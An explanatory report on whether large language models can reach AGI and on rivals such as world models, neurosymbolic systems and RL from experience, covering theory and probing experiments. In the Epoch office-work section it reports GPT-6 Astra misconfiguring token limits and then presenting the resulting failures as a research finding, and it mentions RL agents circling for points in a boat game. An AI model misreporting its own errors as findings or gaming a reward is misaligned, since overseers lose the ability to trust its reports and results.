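# Alternatives and complements to large language models on the way to artificial general intelligence

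## How large language models work and what the alternatives would change

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and often images, then refine it with further training. LLMs are the leading approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in late 2026, but several prominent researchers doubt that they will become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, as saying before he left that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". The sceptics disagree about what is missing. Some want learned models of how the world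 behaves, or systems that learn by trial and error from scratch. Others want explicit symbols and rules, different network architectures or different hardware. Whether any of these would replace LLMs or be combined with them depends a good deal on what an LLM already contains.

### How developers make a language model

A program first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about a hundred thousand. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, which the network updates layer by layer. The network then uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token. Almost every LLM does this with the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention, through which each token draws information from others. In "the river burst its bank", the vector for "bank" starts out the same as it would in a sentence about money,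 and attention uses information from "river" to shift it towards the riverside sense.

The network computes three vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The token then receives the weighted average of the values. Because the network compares every token with all earlier ones, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Much of the work on rival architectures is a response to this growth.

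During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Gradient descent then slightly changes the weights, the adjustable numbers on the network's connections, in the direction that lowers the penalty. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Predicting so much varied text well requires grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, though how much of the world the network captures is disputed.

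A pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward came mostly from human ratings at first, but it increasingly comes from programs that check mathematics or code, a method called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because of this further training, it is now perhaps only half right to describe an LLM as an imitator of text. Over the past year, these later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining in their use of computing power, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

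Extra computation at answer time also improves the results. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, sample many attempts and pick among them, look things up, or run code. For longer jobs, developers turn an LLM into an agent by adding an ordinary program that builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks progress and loops until the task is done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a harness.

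Developers freeze a model's weights before release, so using the model doesn't change them. After a month of work on a company's code, a model has the same weights as before, and the network itself has learned nothing. The model can still use whatever is in its context, the text it is currently processing, and the software running the model can save notes and feed them back later.

### What would count as AGI, and where the models stand

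Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They draw no sharp line because they treat intelligence as a continuum, which they formalize with the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Nobody can compute this score, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular product qualifies as AGI.

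People therefore disagree about whether current models are AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its co-founder Greg Brockman declared that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, calling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Current models are jagged in that they far exceed the median person at many tasks and fall short at others. Whether they count as AGI depends on which tasks matter, whom they are compared with, and how often they have to succeed.

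Leading models have little room left to improve on fixed tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to Latent Space. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements outside tests, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

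Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures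 as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met the employee standard. Even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short, which suggests that the benchmarks behind it miss something that matters at work. The test is limited because it covers one small organisation, whose staff graded work that might replace theirs. The test also changes as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

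### Five shortfalls and the proposed cures

Critics of LLMs often cite five weaknesses. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and some also apply to the alternatives.

**Learning after deployment.** Developers choose to freeze a model's weights partly because further training on new material tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The proposed solution is continual learning, which means acquiring lasting new knowledge after deployment without losing what was learned before. Some alternative architectures address the problem indirectly by replacing attention over the whole text with a compact running state that the network updates as it reads, so that it could in principle keep reading indefinitely. A more radical approach is RL from experience, in which an agent acquires its abilities from the consequences of its own actions, with little or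 no human text to start from. David Silver, who led RL research at Google DeepMind until 2026, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue this approach.

Adam Marblestone, head of the research organisation Convergent Research, told the news site Transformer that LLMs take on a rough average of human values from their training data, and that developers can then adjust these values. An agent that learns from reward alone, without human text, lacks this starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, RL agents drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

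**Sample efficiency** is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. Transformer compares a learner in Florida, who must log 50 supervised hours before getting a driving licence, with the model that drives Waymo's robotaxis, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a good one, but Waymo's driver learns from experience and is not an LLM, so it counts against current machine learning as a whole. It also leaves out what a teenage learner got from evolution and from sixteen years of moving about. A result from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out unfamiliar environments by acting in them, points the other way. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of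 levels. The model did this after an enormous amount of training, which the human players did without.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. An agent can use these predictions to test actions in simulation and run real trials only when they are needed.

**Predicting physical consequences.** World models are also supposed to supply what text leaves out, such as what happens to a full glass when someone pulls the tablecloth. Some generate every pixel of the expected scene. LeCun's preferred design, JEPA, predicts in a latent space, a network's compressed internal representation of its input, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. A competing approach in robotics keeps the language model. A vision-language-action model (VLA), usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, turns images and instructions into robot movements.

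**Reliability over long tasks.** Small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time; at 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete whole freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at a quality that a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index appeared, and Claude Fable 5, an earlier relative of Fable 5.2, later completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Models show a similar weakness when they do research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which frontier models tried to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers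 had recently published. Their best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains.

The calculation of compounding errors assumes that nothing catches the mistakes. A neurosymbolic system can catch some of them by combining a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, such as logic, programs or a proof checker. The network proposes steps, and the symbolic part can reject bad ones. Advocates of world models instead think long plans fail because LLMs lack a good model of cause and effect. Yuan Cao, co-founder of the neurosymbolic company Unreasonable Labs, goes further and argues that LLMs alone cannot produce truly new ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim hard to defend. When two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the design problem that Cao's company had used as a showcase, it came up with a similar solution.

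**Energy use.** A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip draws many hundreds. Neuromorphic chips are modelled on the brain. They keep memory beside computation and often compute only when a signal arrives. They have to compete with conventional computing, which keeps getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, without a change of paradigm.

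### An old argument about built-in knowledge

Researchers have disagreed over neural networks and symbolic AI for about as long as the field has existed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. By the early 1970s most researchers preferred symbolic AI, which meant writing down expert knowledge as rules. One group interviewed doctors and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then statements for diagnosing bacterial infections. The rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words, and the systems broke easily. Neural networks became dominant again after 2012, when one called AlexNet showed what larger networks and more computing power could achieve. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods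 that exploit growing computing power usually end up beating methods built on human insight into the problem.

The lesson counts most directly against hand-written rules, though people often cite it in defence of LLMs. World models and RL are general learning methods too, and Silver was Sutton's student. Genewein and colleagues qualify the lesson in a way that helps the sceptics, pointing out that brute-force search fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess. Breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly, with better starting assumptions and learned shortcuts. More computation helps once someone finds a method that uses it well.

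### Evolution or paradigm shift

Much of the disagreement over whether LLMs are "enough" comes from people counting different things as an LLM. Genewein and colleagues clear up part of it by distinguishing an evolution of the current paradigm from a paradigm shift. They take the current paradigm to be pretraining of large transformers, several rounds of fine-tuning, frozen weights, and extra computation at answer time. They report a fairly broad consensus that this recipe, as it stands, will not reach human-level AGI. An *evolution* adds something that a large community is already working on with frontier-scale models, such as much longer memory, continual learning, or training agents to make sound decisions in interactive environments. A *paradigm shift* is a more drastic break, such as an entirely new architecture or optimisation procedure. Their possible examples include neuromorphic hardware,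 RL in place of text prediction as the first stage of training, and explicit world models. They think shifts will most likely come if evolution stops producing progress.

The line between shifts and evolutions is blurry. It depends partly on how many people work on an idea, which has little to do with how the idea functions. The report lists explicit world models among the possible shifts but robust internal ones, whether added or emergent, among the evolutions. RL also falls into both categories, since every leading LLM already goes through it as a late stage of training. A more practical test is to ask whether the finished system still contains a pretrained language model and what would happen if it were removed. By that test, a proof checker attached to an LLM is an addition, and an agent that learns everything from its own experience is a replacement.

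### Levels of maturity and kinds of evidence

The approaches also differ in maturity, which can be divided into four levels. An approach may be *argued on paper*. It may be *shown in the laboratory*, where somebody has built it and it works on at least one task. It may have proved *better than an LLM-based rival in a matched comparison*, an experiment in which both methods get the same data, computing budget and test. Or it may be *in routine use*. Not every technology goes through these levels in order. One can reach routine use without a matched comparison, because Waymo's passengers, for example, need a car that drives safely, whether or not an LLM could have learned to drive as well from the same data.

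Different kinds of evidence support different claims. A mathematical proof applies to every system that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, but those assumptions may include unlimited computation or a perfectly trained agent. A matched comparison is the best way to attribute a gain to a particular method, but it is usually done at a small scale, and the ranking of methods can change at larger scales. Contests test whole systems on problems the entrants have not seen, but teams have different budgets and combine many techniques, so a win rarely shows which factor produced it. A deployment record shows that a system works outside the laboratory, though on tasks its owner selected and often with people ready to intervene. A survey shows what informed people expect, which is most useful for questions that no experiment has yet tested.

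## What theory proves about the ingredients of general intelligence

Theorists have tried to work out from first principles whether general intelligence needs something that LLMs lack. Their proofs rest on assumptions that real systems meet only in part, and how relevant the proofs are to the choice between LLMs and the alternatives depends mostly on those assumptions.

### AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can run

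Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. The agent interacts with its environment for *m* cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which may be zero most of the time. A chess-playing agent might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing until the game ends. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

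$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left(r_k+\cdots+r_m\right)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that could be generating everything the agent experiences, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum covers every program that reproduces the agent's past observations and rewards and then produces one particular future. Each program is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. This part is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s that favours the simplest explanations consistent with the evidence.

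Everything to the left of that sum is planning. The agent averages total future reward over the possible observations (the Σ signs) and picks the best action (the max signs). These steps alternate because the agent sees each observation before choosing its next action. The formula joins prediction to planning by using the predictor's weights as the planner's probabilities. The agent needs no separate bonus for exploring, since an action that rules out wrong programs tends to raise later reward. No agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments with these weights, so AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.

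No computer can run AIXI. The last sum in its definition covers infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a long time without output will ever produce any. For some uncomputable quantities, an algorithm can give provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI in its default form fails even this weaker standard. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and establishing such a tie is too hard. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best meets the standard, though nobody can say how long it must run.

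Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already proposed a version that limits programs to a length of *l* bits and a running time of *t*. Its computing time grows as *t* times 2 to the power *l*. At 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text, there are about 10³⁰ candidate programs. A much cruder approximation combined a data-compression method with a sampled search of possible futures. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

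The weights depend on the choice of universal computer, a problem that more computing power would not fix. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, where a different one adds at most a constant number of mistakes, but it can be ruinous for an agent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed weights under which any departure from some arbitrary policy probably brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects more than a very small reward from it, so it never gathers the evidence that the danger is not real. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is subjective, because AIXI can score close to the minimum when the score uses different weights from its own.

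AIXI therefore specifies what the parts of an ideal agent would do, but not how to build them with a practical amount of computation or which starting assumptions to give them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a practical remedy for bad starting assumptions may be to train a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This is close to LLM pretraining, and they take AIXI as some theoretical support for the current approach, with search and planning added to the predictor. LeCun's proposed agents, which use a world model to search for actions, fit AIXI's formula at least as well.

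The ideal agent may not need a separate model of its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts the total reward that would follow each available action, without simulating the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour, provided that its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards. This condition is awkward because those rewards depend on the agent's own future actions. AIXI has a related limitation. It considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot represent itself or its equals as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that share an environment with others of their kind.

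### Why a general agent must know how its world works

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, proving that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals has learned how its environment behaves, whatever its architecture.

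The environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A sequence of sub-goals specifies whether the agent must achieve each one now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is one such sequence or a choice between several, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

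The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to *n*, it must satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

$$\Pr(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\Pr(\text{policy }\pi\text{ succeeds})$$

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed 60% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem states that for any *n* above 1, the choices of such an agent determine an estimate of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

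$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with δ = 0 at depth 51 reveals the probability to within 0.1, and one at depth 5,001 to within 0.01. Raising δ to 0.5 at depth 51 loosens the bound only to 0.14, so even an agent that succeeds at long tasks half as often as the best possible policy must contain a good deal of information about its environment.

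The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and a questioner wants to learn this probability from the agent. Each goal involves pressing the button ten times, and the agent can aim for the door to open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first action shows which it has picked. When *r* is 2, "more than two" is the better bet, with a 62% chance. When *r* is 3, "at most three" is better, at 65%. A perfect agent therefore switches at three, and three out of ten gives the estimate 0.3. More presses make the estimate more precise. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which is why the error bound depends on δ.

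Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but they still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 51 allows an error about six times as large as that probability, even for a perfect agent. The theorem also does not cover agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not its probability of success.

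*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the original assumptions. The first was that the agent never acts at random. A randomising agent could hide what it knows by choosing between the two outcomes at random, but it would then lose up to half of the achievable success rate. The proof therefore requires δ below one half, and the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, though with worse constants. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that do not randomise, goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, whereas the original proof used goals that combine exponentially many.

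The extension to partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and nothing penalises delay. The optimal agent can wander at random until it happens to complete the goal, perhaps without noticing, and needs to know only which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent can observe, it might not have to know the true probabilities at all. Robots and software agents are closer to that case, so it is still unclear how far the theorem applies in realistic settings.

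Requiring competence at every goal up to a given depth suits current models badly because their abilities are so uneven. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions using only the goal and the current state cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level under 100% as goals get deeper without limit. They therefore test knowledge one transition at a time. An online shopping agent, for example, may need to predict accurately what happens when it submits the checkout form, but can be quite wrong about pages it never uses. For a transition with probability 0.5, a depth of 50 and δ of 0.05 on the goals that isolate it, their bound on the error is about 0.025, compared with 0.10 from the original formula. However, their certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it suits simulators and other environments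 that the tester already understands.

These theorems show that the environment's behaviour can be reconstructed from the agent's choices, so the agent must hold that information, though not necessarily in a separate module. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses it for planning, but they think the result strengthens the case for building explicit world models, because an agent has to learn the information anyway. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but the theorem supports the case for LLMs equally well if they are competent enough, and whether LLMs do hold such information has to be tested by experiment. Kim and Lee's agent is not a counterexample, because it learns to maximise a single stream of reward, whereas the theorem concerns agents that can pursue any of a large set of goals on request.

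### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of sequential operations each time it predicts a token, however long the text. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that this limits what it can compute. They assume that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Under that assumption, everything a transformer can compute in one pass falls within TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if their gates can take majority votes and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Roughly, constant-depth circuits can carry out the sums and comparisons in each layer, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another constant-depth circuit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends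 the limit to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

Tracking five cups through a long list of shuffles probably lies outside TC⁰. It is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as complexity theorists generally believe, then no single transformer can find the final positions in one pass for lists of every length. That assumption deserves some attention at present because Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a different conjecture that the field has long considered safe to assume.

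Writing down intermediate steps removes much of the limit. A model can write the positions of the cups after each shuffle, so each new pass has only one shuffle to work out. In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it adds little. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers with small changes to their architecture can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check, including the cup problem. With polynomially many steps, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Since current LLMs routinely write long chains of reasoning, the one-pass limit is a poor argument that they cannot reason, though it gives better reason to expect that some problems will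 require many tokens.

Rival architectures don't automatically escape this limit. Merrill, Sabharwal and a colleague showed in 2024 that common state-space models, including Mamba, are also confined to TC⁰, even though they read a text into a compact running state that might seem well suited to following the cups. The update to that state is simple enough for hardware to process all the tokens in parallel, but this simplicity restricts what the state can track. Merrill and Sabharwal had expected something like this, because they thought the limit would apply to any architecture that can be trained in parallel at massive scale.

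Training in parallel need not limit a model as much as earlier results suggested. Some newer recurrent designs, such as RWKV-7, train in parallel but use a richer update that lets them recognise every regular language in one pass. A transformer can gain the same ability if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Both have a theoretical advantage over a transformer with a fixed number of layers that doesn't write out intermediate steps. However, the proofs concern inputs of unlimited length, and a large enough fixed model can handle every input up to a given length. Even where suitable weights provably exist, training may not find them.

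### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Each written step is also a chance to go wrong. LeCun has argued since at least 2023 that this dooms models that produce text one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. An answer of *n* tokens then stays acceptable with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens, as in the earlier 100-step example, and about 0.004% for 1,000. This calculation is correct if errors are independent and nothing can undo them.

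Success can be more or less likely than LeCun's formula predicts, depending on how independence fails. If errors cluster in particular tasks, so that a model gets nearly every step right on 99 tasks and nearly every step wrong on the hundredth, it may average a 1% error rate per step and still complete 99% of the tasks. If the risk is instead concentrated in a few difficult steps within every task, success is slightly less likely than the formula predicts. For example, a task with five steps that each carry a 20% risk and 95 safe steps also averages a 1% risk per step, and it succeeds 33% of the time. If one mistake makes the next more likely, recovery is harder, but the formula's result doesn't change because it already counts the first mistake as fatal.

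The assumption that nobody can correct a mistake matters more. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes whatever the checker rejects. The effective error rate drops from 1% to about 0.1%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. A 1,000-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time, so this checker extends the length of feasible tasks about tenfold but doesn't make it unlimited. A proof checker that accepts no invalid step reduces the error rate for that kind of mistake to zero, and success then depends only on whether the model finds a valid step before its budget runs out.

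Large software projects show how much correction can achieve. Under the simple formula, the AI translation of a 500,000-line program mentioned earlier would almost certainly have failed, because even with an error rate of one in 100,000 lines, the chance of getting every line right at the first attempt is below 1%. But the first attempt doesn't have to be perfect, since compilers and tests reveal many of the errors. LLMs can also notice mistakes in their own reasoning and go back, and an unusual word rarely makes an answer wrong. They are less dependable where no outside check exists. In Epoch's pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra presented its own faulty settings as a research finding, and the mistake remained in the conclusions.

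The same objection applies to LeCun's preferred alternative. LeCun (2026) says in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, that LLM-based agents merely map the current state to an action, while his own agents search for a sequence of actions whose predicted consequences accomplish the task. The world model looks several steps ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next, so its errors can build up too. Richens and colleagues make the same point about planning in general, saying that longer plans need a more accurate model.

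LeCun proposes to limit the damage with a hierarchy of predictions. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans only how to reach the airport and catch a flight, and lower levels work out how to leave the office and find a taxi. Each level predicts only a few steps, and the upper levels leave out details that can't be predicted. An agent can also revise its plan after each new observation, as LLM agents do when they run a test and read the result. The case for a world model is strongest where a real mistake would do serious harm or be impossible to reverse. A coding agent can easily rerun a failed test, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass, so it has to predict the fall beforehand.

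## Tests of whether language models already model the world

An LLM could predict the glass's fall without a separate world model if next-token training had already produced one inside it. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't show whether a particular network has one. The best-known experiments on this question used small transformers trained from scratch on a single kind of sequence, which let researchers compare what the network had learned with a world they fully understood.

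### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, and the network was never given the board or the rules.

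After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation can't explain this. When Li and colleagues trained a network without any of the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers used probing to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. This probe had to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. If it succeeds on games it has not seen, the activations contain that information. An untrained network with random weights is a useful baseline, since its activations also preserve some information about the moves.

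A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. A probe with its own hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, against about 26% for the untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a linear probe is enough for the same network if it labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. This strengthens the finding, because a simpler probe has less capacity to compute the board state itself.

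A network can contain information that has no effect on its output, so Li and colleagues also tested whether editing the activations changed the output, a method called intervention. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, and repeated the edit at each later layer so that the network would not restore the original. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Without the edits, the average would have been 2.68.

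The intervention worked equally well on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in the network's training data, so it was probably computing legal moves from some internal version of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

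### A street map that fails under detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary game to show that predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

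Vafa and colleagues therefore examined longer continuations, using routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections, and each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer was trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

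The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

Two drivers who reach the same intersection by different routes, and have the same destination, face the same choices from then on. The networks often treated such cases differently. On a score where 1 is perfect, the network trained on random wanderings got 0.50 and the other two got 0.10 or less. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors can't account for this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own errors,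 the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

They then forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal ones. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The network trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns. In Othello, likewise, a network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced moves on it, while the one trained on random games was nearly perfect.

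Much of the fragility therefore came from the training data, since the routes of good drivers and the games of good players rarely include what happens after a bad choice. This weakens the taxi study as an argument against next-token prediction. But the network trained on random routes also produced an incoherent map, so a network can handle most detours and still lack a consistent map of the city.

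### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would similarly get from orbits to a general law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, about 20 billion tokens. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

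The test was how the network would generalise from a little new information. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a simple learner given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

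The same approach limits what the Othello result shows. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board, the networks often predicted a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The networks seem to have recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not always the rest of it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with orbits to how positions were turned into tokens. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, with a random starting vector. The network had to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly.

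Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise so that the networks learned to correct small errors. A network given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only two positions encoded the force better (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

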